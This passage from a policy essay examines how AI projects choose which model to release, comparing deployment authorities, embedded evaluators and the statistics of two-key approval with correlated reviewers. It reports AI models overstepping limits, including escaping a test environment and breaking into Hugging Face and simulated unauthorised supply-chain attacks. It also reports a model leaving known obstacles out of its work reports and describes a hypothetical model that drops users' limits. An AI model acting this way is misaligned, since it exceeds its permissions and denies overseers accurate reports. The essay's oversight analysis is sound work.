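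The decision also followed a summer of incidents. In July OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then wrote a new test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted target. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released on 3 September, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. It also calls GPT-6 Astra the company's most aligned model. OpenAI had learned from a failure, as a selector should, but only after its models had attacked another company's systems. No release test could have prevented that attack, because it happened before any decision to release.

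A different test ranked the two models in the opposite order. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. The attacks were simulated, according to Mint. Both results can be true because the tests used different tasks. But a director who had seen only OpenAI's figure of zero could easily have concluded that overstepping was no longer a problem.

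OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to system card extracts quoted by thezvi, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still be better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, since the extracts compare it with the older GPT-6. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had improved the model enough to meet its standard or decided to accept some less candid reporting the second time.

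### From single releases to a contest between teams

None of these cases involved several teams in one organisation offering finished models to the same directors. The closest case is the GPT-4o A/B test, which compared an old version with a new one from the same developer. Models do compete on Chatbot Arena, but a misleading ranking there does not take the losing models out of use, whereas a consolidated project's choice would.

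It is also impossible to tell from these cases how often release tests fail. A missed fault becomes public only if somebody notices it, and a developer that drops a bad model before release need not announce it. The tests' failures and successes are therefore both under-counted, and nobody knows which is under-counted more.

These cases are most relevant to whether a selector has a blind spot at all. OpenAI admits to having one in 2025, and the conflicting results on GPT-6 Astra suggest that a model can score well on one test of overstepping and badly on another. The cases are much less useful for judging whether competition makes models with hidden flaws more likely to win. Only the GPT-4o update offers even weak evidence of that, and users may have liked it for reasons other than its flattery.

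When GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests, OpenAI had no finished alternative to launch, and it waited seven weeks for GPT-6.2. A contest might have made the right decision easier in this respect, because directors with four candidates could have rejected the first and considered the second the same day. Rejecting a model over a visible flaw, or even a tester's hunch, causes less delay when other candidates are ready, provided they don't have the same fault.

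## Would a separate authority over deployment catch what project leaders miss?

A separate authority with the final say over deployment would stop many models whose flaws the project's leaders know about but play down because they want a release. Leaders can also miss flaws because they don't know what to look for, and a separate authority would catch those only if it could test models in ways the project does not.

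### Two ways to approve a bad model

Suppose that over several years a project's teams offer 100 flawed models, and the project's tests flag 60 of them. The leaders are behind schedule and explain away half of the warnings, so they deploy 30 flagged models and the 40 that the tests missed, or 70 in all. An authority that saw the same results but had no stake in the schedule might reject every flagged model. It would still deploy the other 40, because nothing in the results distinguishes them from sound models.

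The authority can get below 40 only with information the leaders lack, so it would share their blind spot if it read only the project's test reports. To catch team C's model, which drops its users' limits in the third week of a job, it would need access to the model itself and enough computing power to run it for a month. It would also need staff who think of trying long jobs, and the power to delay the release until the trial ended. Finally, it would need its own budget, because leaders who controlled the money could cut the trial as wasteful.

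A separate authority could even know less than the project leaders do. Before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, some of its expert testers had sensed that something was off. A company's managers can ask such testers what they mean, but an outside body that receives only scores may never learn that anyone had doubts.

A separate authority matters most when project leaders have hidden a flaw. A director who has secretly made a model loyal to himself knows what the tests miss and doesn't want them fixed. An outside authority could object more easily than his own staff, but to find the loyalty it would probably have to inspect the training data and the record of who changed what, since ordinary tests may never trigger the loyal behavior.

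### A board that can say no

Hastings-Woodhouse designed such an authority for a hypothetical US government project that has taken over all AGI development. An act of Congress would give binding power to a civilian board of technical experts. She based it partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints that board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Her board would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors who work on site.

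The project would need the board's consent before and after pre-training a model, before using it internally, and before giving it access to more systems, data or computing power. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. A supermajority of the board would have to accept it. The burden of proof would be on the builders, so if they could not show that a step was safe, the project would stop there, even if no one had shown that the step was dangerous.

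The board would judge technical safety and leave strategy to others. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the two are hard to separate, because worry about a foreign rival could affect how much risk the members accept.

Three other arrangements would supply the board with information:

- A risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of each kind of catastrophe at every checkpoint. It would take no part in managing the risks, so it would have no decisions of its own to defend.
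- An internal audit team would check that the project followed its own rules, and would try to show how its safety methods could fail.
- A dissent channel would let staff contest a decision. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version, three people, ideally from outside the complainant's chain of command, review the case. A representative can speak for someone who wants to stay anonymous, and the complainant can appeal.

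The risk monitoring team and the dissent channel mainly protect against bad motives, although a tester could also use the channel to take a hunch to the board. The audit team is aimed most directly at blind spots, because its job includes looking for gaps in the project's tests.

One board would still make the final deployment decision, and its members would all read the same safety case, written by the builders. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes drawing the audit team from much the same pool of experts as the board. That pool is small, so the auditors may miss gaps because they share the assumptions of the people who left them.

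She did not design the board for rival teams, and a four-team project would have to decide when to consult it. If the board saw only the winner, it could reject C but would have no reason to prefer D. If it saw all four candidates, it could run its own trials on each before the directors chose.

### NASA's safety office had a signature

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

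NASA already had a separate safety office, which signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly. But the shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work and decided how much of it to buy. In meetings, the safety staff almost always had less information than their colleagues and less capacity to analyse it. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four safety roles, and NASA expected him to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

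After the Challenger disaster of 1986, a presidential commission asked NASA for an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA set up the office but did not give its head that authority, and the programmes and centres still funded safety work across the agency. Congress's auditors criticised this funding arrangement in 1990, and the Columbia investigators found the same problems in 2003.

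NASA's failure was partly a matter of motive. The programme had a schedule to keep, and over 22 years its managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance issue. When engineers asked for pictures of the damaged shuttle in orbit, managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without evidence that might have shown it. Others wrote worried emails that never reached the managers in charge of the mission.

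NASA also lacked reliable knowledge of the damage. Engineers estimated it with a program called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater could model. The engineers who ran it were new to the work, and nobody from the safety office stepped in. After the accident, the investigators tested the wing panels themselves. They argued that with a strong safety culture, NASA's own safety experts would have had the authority to run such tests. Requiring a second approval would not have been enough, because whoever gave it would have seen the same misleading estimate.

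The investigators recommended an engineering authority with its own money from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the technical standards, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, in a report by Warwick for FlightGlobal.

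The next launch suggests the limits of a separate authority. NASA created independent engineering capacity and flew again in July 2005, according to BTW Media. An outside group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations that applied before the flight. A large piece of foam then came off a different part of the tank. NASA knew by then that foam was dangerous, and its engineers were looking for the problem, but they still didn't know enough to prevent it.

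### The submarine programme that sets its own terms

The Columbia investigators contrasted NASA with organisations that had mostly avoided disaster. One was the US Navy, which began its SUBSAFE programme in 1963, two months after the submarine Thresher sank. The managers in charge of building submarines cannot relax a SUBSAFE requirement unless two other bodies agree. One has final authority over the technical requirements, and the other verifies that submarines comply with them. Budget pressure has relatively little effect on SUBSAFE or the organisations that carry it out.

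The Aerospace Corporation does a similar job for US Air Force satellite launches. When the investigators studied it, about 2,200 of its 3,200 staff were technical, and it had its own laboratories and engineering analysis. It followed each launch from the design stage and sent the air force a formal letter once it had verified that the rocket was ready. Of the launches it checked, 2.9 per cent failed, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector.

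That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the air force and commercial companies may have used different rockets and spent different amounts on each launch. The investigators also chose these organisations for their good records, so they would have left out any with the same structure but worse luck.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody has a list of the ways a new AI model might go wrong. The navy had a good idea of what to look for. After the loss of Thresher it concentrated on flooding, and it could write requirements to prevent that and check each submarine against them. An authority modelled on SUBSAFE would be good at making sure that every team met the existing requirements, but somebody would still have to notice that they did not cover the third week.

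One SUBSAFE rule does carry over well. The navy limited how deep a submarine could go and how it could manoeuvre until the vessel was recertified. A deployment authority could approve a model only for jobs no longer than those it had tested. C would then work for at most two days at a time, and its flaw would not appear. The authority would not need to know about the flaw, only that nobody had tested C on longer jobs. But tests differ from real use in many other ways, and a model restricted to exactly the test conditions would be useless.

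### Boeing checked its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a government agency that did not build or sell the Boeing 737 MAX, could have kept airlines from flying it by refusing to certify it. The FAA certified it, and two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply.

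The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Several FAA engineers learned of the change only after the first crash. In October 2019 an international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

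The FAA had no aircraft to sell, but it reintroduced a commercial motive by delegating checks to Boeing employees. Investigators for the House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had surveyed these employees in 2016, and that 39 per cent of those who replied had perceived undue pressure.

NASA's safety office was weak partly because it depended on the programme it was supposed to check. The FAA could withhold a certificate without Boeing's agreement, but it still approved a dangerous design because it relied on Boeing for its knowledge. A deployment authority that judged each team's safety case without running its own tests would be in the FAA's position.

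### Who can stop a release today?

AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to deploy a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, requires a safety review before a model advances to each new stage. Reviewers may take their decisions to the internal Safety Advisory Group, and the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee and the full board could delay a launch. A company can decide against its own commercial interests, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

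OpenAI also wants something close to Hastings-Woodhouse's safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new capabilities bring complications that are hard to predict.

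Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The policy therefore makes caution depend on the position of rivals, which is a problem of motive. Hastings-Woodhouse sees an advantage in a single government project, which could set one group of pause thresholds without fearing that a less careful American company would overtake it. The project could still fear being overtaken by a foreign rival.

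In September, Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with employee-like access, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. On 15 October, Anthropic gave that access to six people from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they have office space, company computers and access to internal tools. They can also publish their findings without prior approval.

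Anthropic can still ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, including the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

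OpenAI's version is more limited. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes these as short pilots, each on a separate subject. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

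Of the four assessments, Transluce's is the most relevant to a selector's blind spot because it directly examines a selection standard, which few arrangements do. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training. But it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

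Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal messages, and OpenAI must approve in advance which employees Apollo can talk to freely, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that conversations with employees "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no common standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

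The voluntary White House accord includes outside auditors but leaves release decisions with each company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its November agreements as partly a way to meet the accord. It also reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general accuses the company of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court can punish a company for what its models have done, but it usually acts after the harm.

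| Arrangement | What the second body can do | Who can stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal | Inspect the project and judge its safety cases | The board, for internal use |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Oversee the company's safety reviews | OpenAI's managers and board |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | No outside body decides | Anthropic's leaders |
| METR at Anthropic | Use internal tools and publish findings | Anthropic |
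| Four evaluators at OpenAI | Study agreed subjects and publish within limits | OpenAI |
| White House accord | Audit the company's safety controls | Each company |

Evaluators who can publish have some influence over a release, since a critical report could embarrass a company or alarm its customers. But under the arrangements announced so far, neither company has given them a vote on whether to release. They can tell a company about a flaw it has missed, but they cannot stop a company that knows about the flaw from going ahead.

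### Would an authority cause too much delay?

A month-long trial by an outside body would delay deployment by a month, and a project worried about China might not want to wait. The authority's incentives could lengthen the delay. The public would blame it for approving a dangerous model, but few people would notice the benefits lost by delaying a safe one, so a cautious official might keep asking for another test.

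An authority that starts early can save much of this time. The Aerospace Corporation began work at the design stage, so it did not have to learn about a rocket in the final weeks. In a four-team project, the authority could start long trials on early versions of each candidate and repeat only the parts that later changes might affect. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once, but requiring approval from increasingly senior people for a longer pause. The approval requirement limits the damage if somebody halts a run by mistake or to sabotage the project.

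Pressure from abroad is harder to deal with because it affects the authority too. If its members believe a rival is six months behind, they may accept risks they would otherwise reject. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later thought mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them rush. She would keep the people who assess foreign progress strictly separate from those who build the models, because the builders might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster.

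### Would the project capture the authority?

*Capture* happens when a regulator comes to serve the organisation it is supposed to check. It can happen through money, as it did at NASA. It can also happen through familiarity, because people who share an office with the builders may find it awkward to doubt them. The Columbia investigators worried about this at the Kennedy Space Center, where NASA had put quality inspectors inside the department that prepared the shuttles.

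A consolidated project could more easily capture the authority overseeing it. If one organisation did all the frontier development, it would employ most of the people who understood the work, so the authority would have to recruit from it, and the authority's staff would have few other places to work afterwards. Separate companies give evaluators more than one possible client or employer, but that does not remove the problem. According to thezvi, The Information has reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an evaluator, and that Goodfire declined to sell.

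Some protections are fairly simple. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Congress could give an authority its own budget and its members long terms. The director of the US Navy's reactor programme serves at least eight years, which gives him less reason to please a possible future employer. Rotating junior staff would make it harder for them to become too friendly with one team.

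Complete isolation would also have a drawback. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, urged federal agencies to keep assessing risks distinct from deciding what to do about them. It did not recommend separating the staff who did the two jobs, because it feared they would stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse does want a separate team for AI, given the stakes, and suggests weekly meetings to share information. An authority has to be close enough to hear about a tester's unease but independent enough to act on it, and there is no formula for how close that is.

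### Can outsiders know enough?

The builders will usually know more about their model than anyone else. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argues that they would spend most of their time trying to keep up with the company's documents and would find problems only in the parts they had time to reach. Large banks, by contrast, have whole teams of resident examiners, and the Aerospace Corporation's technical staff is larger still, at 2,200.

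More staff would help with this, but they would also need the right skills. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An authority staffed by people trained in the project's methods would tend to repeat the project's tests.

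Even a small authority can examine things the builders have not, if it chooses its subjects well, and it can do so without knowing more than they do about everything. For example, if the project ran 10,000 short trials, the authority could run one that lasted a month. A second review adds more when it misses different things from the first, and outsiders with different experience may miss fewer of the same things than another team of insiders would.

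Requiring builders to show that a model is safe can also make up for some ignorance, because the authority can refuse a model it does not understand. But this works only if it can recognise a bad safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's. If the authority kept strictly to her rule, it would have to refuse those models until the science improved, and she thinks the project should be prepared for that. If the authority were under pressure to approve something, it would have to accept weaker evidence and rely on the builders' judgement again.

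## How much does a second required approval add?

A second required approval can stop nine in ten of the unsafe models that get past the first, or none of them, depending on whether the second party makes the same mistakes as the first. A project already has this kind of dual-key release if its leaders pick a model and a deployment authority must then consent. The second approval could also come from another government or from one of the teams that lost the contest.

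### All must approve, or any one may

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1984) showed how approval rules turn individuals' mistakes into an organisation's mistakes. They compared two extremes. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a *polyarchy*, it goes ahead as soon as any reviewer approves it, as when an inventor turned down by one investor can try the next. Hierarchies reject more good projects, and polyarchies accept more bad ones.

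Suppose each reviewer approves a certain kind of project with probability *p*, and *n* reviewers decide independently. The project goes ahead with probability

- pⁿ if all must approve
- 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if any one may.

Suppose each of two reviewers passes 90 per cent of good candidates and 10 per cent of bad ones. If both must approve, 0.9² = 81 per cent of the good candidates and 0.1² = 1 per cent of the bad ones get through. If one approval is enough, the figures are 99 and 19 per cent.

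Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, in which a fixed number of members must agree. With the same reviewers, a rule of two out of three passes 97 per cent of good candidates and 3 per cent of bad ones, which is better than a single reviewer on both counts. They remark that if reviewing cost nothing, an organisation could easily reach perfect decisions by adding reviewers, but this holds only if the reviewers' errors are independent.

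They also showed that an organisation should require more approvals when its pool of projects is worse. In the 1984 paper, they judged the conditions that favour polyarchies to be more plausible, but they were writing about economic projects in general. Someone choosing AI models doesn't know how bad the pool is, and one bad choice could do far more damage than a failed investment.

### The second test, step by step

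In the single-test example, the test passes 90 of the 100 aligned models and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones, so an approved model has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. Now suppose a second party with an equally good test must also approve.

If the two tests err independently, the second passes 81 of the 90 aligned models (90 per cent) and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones (10 per cent). Of the 90 models approved by both tests, 81 are then aligned, or 90 per cent.

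If the tests tend to make the same mistakes, we need the correlation between their results, written ρ. For two tests that each pass a kind of model with probability *p*,

chance that both pass it = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Independence gives the first term, and the second is the excess from shared errors. Let ρ be 0.5 among aligned and misaligned models alike.

- Misaligned models pass both tests with probability 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, which is 49.5 of the 900.
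- Aligned models pass both with probability 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.855, which is 85.5 of the 100.
- An approved model is aligned with probability 85.5/135, or 63 per cent.

If the second party repeats the first party's test and gets the same results, ρ is 1. Then 90 models of each kind pass, and the chance is still 50 per cent.

| Rule | Aligned models approved, of 100 | Misaligned models approved, of 900 | Chance that an approved model is aligned | Chance that four teams offer at least one approved model |
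| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One test | 90 | 90 | 50% | 55% |
| Either of two independent tests | 99 | 171 | 37% | 72% |
| Both of two independent tests | 81 | 9 | 90% | 31% |
| Both, with a correlation of 0.5 | 85.5 | 49.5 | 63% | 44% |
| Both, the same test twice | 90 | 90 | 50% | 55% |
| Two of three independent tests | 97 | 25 | 79% | 41% |

A shared blind spot of modest size can produce a correlation of 0.5. Suppose about 5 per cent of misaligned models have a flaw like C's, which neither test can detect, and each test independently passes 5 per cent of the rest. Each test then passes 10 per cent of misaligned models, as before, and the correlation is 0.5. Of the 49.5 misaligned models that pass both tests, about 47 have the undetectable flaw. A third test of the same kind would stop only two more models, while a month-long trial that detected C's flaw nine times in ten would stop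 about 43.

### Good models refused

In the example, the second test rejects 81 misaligned models but also 9 aligned ones. Leaving aside the cost of testing, it is worth adding if the harm from deploying one misaligned model is more than a ninth of the benefit from deploying an aligned one.

A second test is harder to justify in a better pool. If 900 of the 1,000 models are aligned, it refuses 81 good models to stop 9 bad ones, so it is worth adding only if a bad model does more than nine times as much harm as a good one does good. Someone who fears that a misaligned model could escape human control would accept that trade-off, but someone worried about a chatbot that flatters its users might not. Correlation between the tests doesn't change the ratio in either pool, since at ρ = 0.5 the second test refuses half as many good models and stops half as many bad ones. But the second test takes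 just as much work to run when it is highly correlated with the first, so it may not be worth running.

When four teams compete, requiring a second approval barely changes the chance that an aligned model is chosen. If the directors pick at random among the approved candidates, the first round with one test ends with an aligned model in use 27 per cent of the time, a misaligned one 27 per cent of the time, and no approved model 45 per cent of the time. With two independent tests, the figures are 28, 3 and 69 per cent. The second test rejects some aligned models, but it also removes misaligned rivals that the directors might have picked instead, and the two effects nearly cancel.

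The main drawback is that 69 per cent of rounds end with nothing to deploy. The directors would then have to send the teams back to work, perhaps for months, and would be under great pressure to ask the second party to reconsider.

The order of the reviews also affects how much work and time they take. If the second party looks only at models that the first has passed, it reviews 180 of the 1,000. But if each review takes a month, an approved model waits two months. Sah and Stiglitz point out that reviewing in sequence causes the longest delays and reviewing all at once the shortest. A project with four candidates and plenty of computing power would probably do better to run both trials at the same time.

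### How many judges are there, really?

The effect of shared errors on a larger panel has a simple formula, which Afrin and Shihab trace to the statistician Leslie Kish. If J judges each make errors of the same size, and the correlation between any two is ρ on average, then

effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

A panel's effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average score would be as reliable as the panel's. Two judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as 2/1.5, or 1.33, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation ρ never raises the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

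Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent judges nine AI judges from seven developers were worth. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The first five judges supplied nine-tenths of that.

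The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 per cent. In Kohli's simulation, independent judges with the same individual weaknesses reached about 94 per cent. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Weighting the votes more cleverly closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when the weighting method could use the correct answers.

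All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 questions, as a nine-key rule would require. They were right on 90.9 per cent of these, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99 per cent. Unanimity was still a useful sign, since 90.9 per cent is well above 72, though judges also tend to agree on easy questions. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

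The formula measures how noisy an average is, but a release decision that requires several approvals depends on how often every reviewer is wrong at once. With two reviewers, that rate can be calculated from their individual error rates and the correlation between their errors. Those figures are not enough for three or more reviewers, and Afrin and Shihab cite a separate study showing that correlations between pairs of models do not reveal how often all of them fail together.

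### Why agreement doesn't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab proved that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If two reviewers score model C at 8.0 and 8.2 out of 10, its true quality could be about 8, or it could be 3 and both reviewers missed the third week. Disagreement shows only the errors that differ from judge to judge. High disagreement can also mislead, because reviewers whose separate errors cancel out will disagree a lot and still be right on average.

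Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the panel, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. For a program, the anchor might be an exact check that it gives the right output. For C, it would be three weeks of real work. Anchors also have errors, which look exactly like an error that all the judges share. Using two anchors with unrelated errors avoids this problem, and Afrin and Shihab think the method is most credible when the anchors work in quite different ways, such as an exact check and a separate judge.

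Putting a guaranteed limit on shared error also takes a great deal of data. Researchers tried it on a set of maths problems, using 80 pairs of answers, and the limit was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful one would need around 100,000 pairs.

### What would make the second key different?

The most direct way for a second approval to add something is for the second party to use a different standard, with conditions that the first party's leaves out, such as longer jobs. OpenAI's test of overstepping and the UK AI Security Institute's test ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders. If release had required approval from both organizations, they would at least have had to explain the difference first.

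New test questions of the same kind help less, because they would still miss C's flaw. Records of real use would be better, since they contain situations that no examiner thought of.

Using different people helps if their training and interests differ. Kohli's figure for human annotators was 5.8 on the first set of questions, against 2.2 for the AI judges, and between 4 and 5 on the others. The comparison is somewhat biased in the humans' favour, since human votes also determined the right answers. Replacing one AI judge with another company's helps less. AI judges favour models that resemble them, and Kohli's nine judges made largely the same mistakes although they came from seven developers.

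A project could estimate the correlation between the two approvers' mistakes by training known flaws into some models, mixing them with sound ones and sending them all to both approvers. If the same flawed models got past both, the second approval would be adding little. The test would cover only the kinds of flaws that somebody had thought to plant.

The losing team is an attractive choice of examiner because its members know how to build such models, understand the directors' tests and would enjoy finding a fault in the winner. But they also have reasons to exaggerate any fault, and they have read the same research as the winning team. The United States has long experience with a similar arrangement.

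### Los Alamos and Livermore

The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California design American nuclear warheads, and during the Cold War they regularly competed for the same job. According to Washington Monthly, Los Alamos scientists thought Livermore was radical and potentially dangerous, while Livermore scientists thought Los Alamos was stodgy. Historians cited by the magazine believe the rivalry gave America the hydrogen bomb sooner. The magazine also says the competition was not always productive, and discusses Livermore's review of the W88, a Los Alamos warhead, at the end of the Cold War.

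In those years the laboratories could explode a design to see whether it worked. After the United States stopped nuclear explosive tests in 1992, they came to depend much more on reviewing each other's work. The National Academies assessed how well this works in *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). (The NNSA is the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the laboratories.) The report found the reviews healthy on the whole and urged Los Alamos and Livermore to keep separate design teams that use different methods. It also warned that reviewers from inside a programme only may be too close to it to notice subtle weaknesses.

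The committee behind the assessment found few cases in which a review had forced a major change of course, which it attributed partly to the designers' skill. It also thought that much of the benefit, perhaps the most important part, comes before the review, when designers recalculate everything they are about to present and notice their own mistakes. A second party could therefore improve the models it examined even if it never refused anything, a benefit that the two-key arithmetic leaves out.

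The committee looked for problems that reviews had missed and found no clear example. But the United States has not carried out a nuclear test since 1992, so an error that both laboratories shared might not have come to light.

The closest parallel to a contest between AI teams is the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Congress started the programme in 2004 to make existing weapons more reliable, longer-lasting and easier to certify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Warheads*. Los Alamos and Livermore each submitted a design, and in March 2007 the NNSA picked Livermore's. The agency's acting head, Thomas D'Agostino, said it had "a robust test pedigree", according to Physics Today's *LLNL gets RRW* (2007). Livermore had adapted a warhead that it tested in 1980 but that the military never deployed, while the Los Alamos design was more adventurous, according to Gusterson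 (2007). Arms Control Today reports that officials were more confident about judging Livermore's design without an underground test.

The officials could not test either design, so they favoured the one closest to a design already tested. Directors who know they have a blind spot could likewise prefer the candidate most like a model with a long record of real use. That would lower the risk of a surprise, but it would also work against the variety that a contest between teams is supposed to produce, because the most original method would have the shortest record.

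The National Academies concluded that the contest produced innovative designs but that the NNSA's handling made it less valuable. The rival laboratories' experts could not criticise each other's designs, or answer criticism, before the formal presentation to officials. The contest left deep resentment at the laboratories and a mistrust of the NNSA that persisted when the committee reported. No one got the chance to find out whether the winning design was viable, so the case can't show whether the officials chose well.

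The committee recommended that the agency write down its requirements and selection criteria before any work begins, and let rivals review each other's designs and respond to criticism before outsiders see the results. AI teams could easily follow the advice on criticism. Publishing the criteria early would make the contest fairer but would also make the tests easier to train for.

### When a second safeguard makes things worse

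The arithmetic treats each reviewer's accuracy as fixed. Sah and Stiglitz defend this for reviewers who share a goal. If each is more likely than not to approve a good project and to reject a bad one, each does best to vote on their own reading, whatever the others do. But that result assumes the accuracy of each reading is fixed, and a reviewer who knows that someone else will check may read less carefully.

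The political scientist Scott Sagan warned about this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards around nuclear sites, and experts urged Congress to add still more. Sagan argued that extra guards could raise the risk they were meant to reduce. He described three ways this could happen:

- *Common-mode error*: safeguards that look separate fail together, or an added part brings a new way for the whole system to fail. A larger guard force is likelier to include a traitor.
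- *Social shirking*: each guard relaxes because others are on duty.
- *Overcompensation*: people who feel better protected take bigger risks.

All three could affect dual-key release. A second party that tests a model needs access to it, which gives thieves another place to steal it from. Directors might accept a doubtful candidate because they expect the authority to review it anyway, while the authority assumes that the directors have covered the basics. Teams might try riskier methods because they believe two reviews will catch any mistake.

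If both reviewers become a little less careful, that is enough to cancel the gain from a second approval. Two independent reviewers who each pass 30 per cent of misaligned models instead of 10 together pass 9 per cent, which is hardly better than one careful reviewer. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the benefit disappears when each reviewer's pass rate rises from 10 to only 17 per cent.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three ideas. Common-mode error could make the system less secure. Shirking wasted effort and made common-mode error worse. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and nobody has measured how large the effects would be among people reviewing AI models.

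In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn suggested further problems with adding guards, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team. He cited interviews with guards as some evidence that these problems had occurred at American nuclear power plants after 2001. But he also stressed, and Sagan accepts, that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that adding guards brings no substantial benefit.

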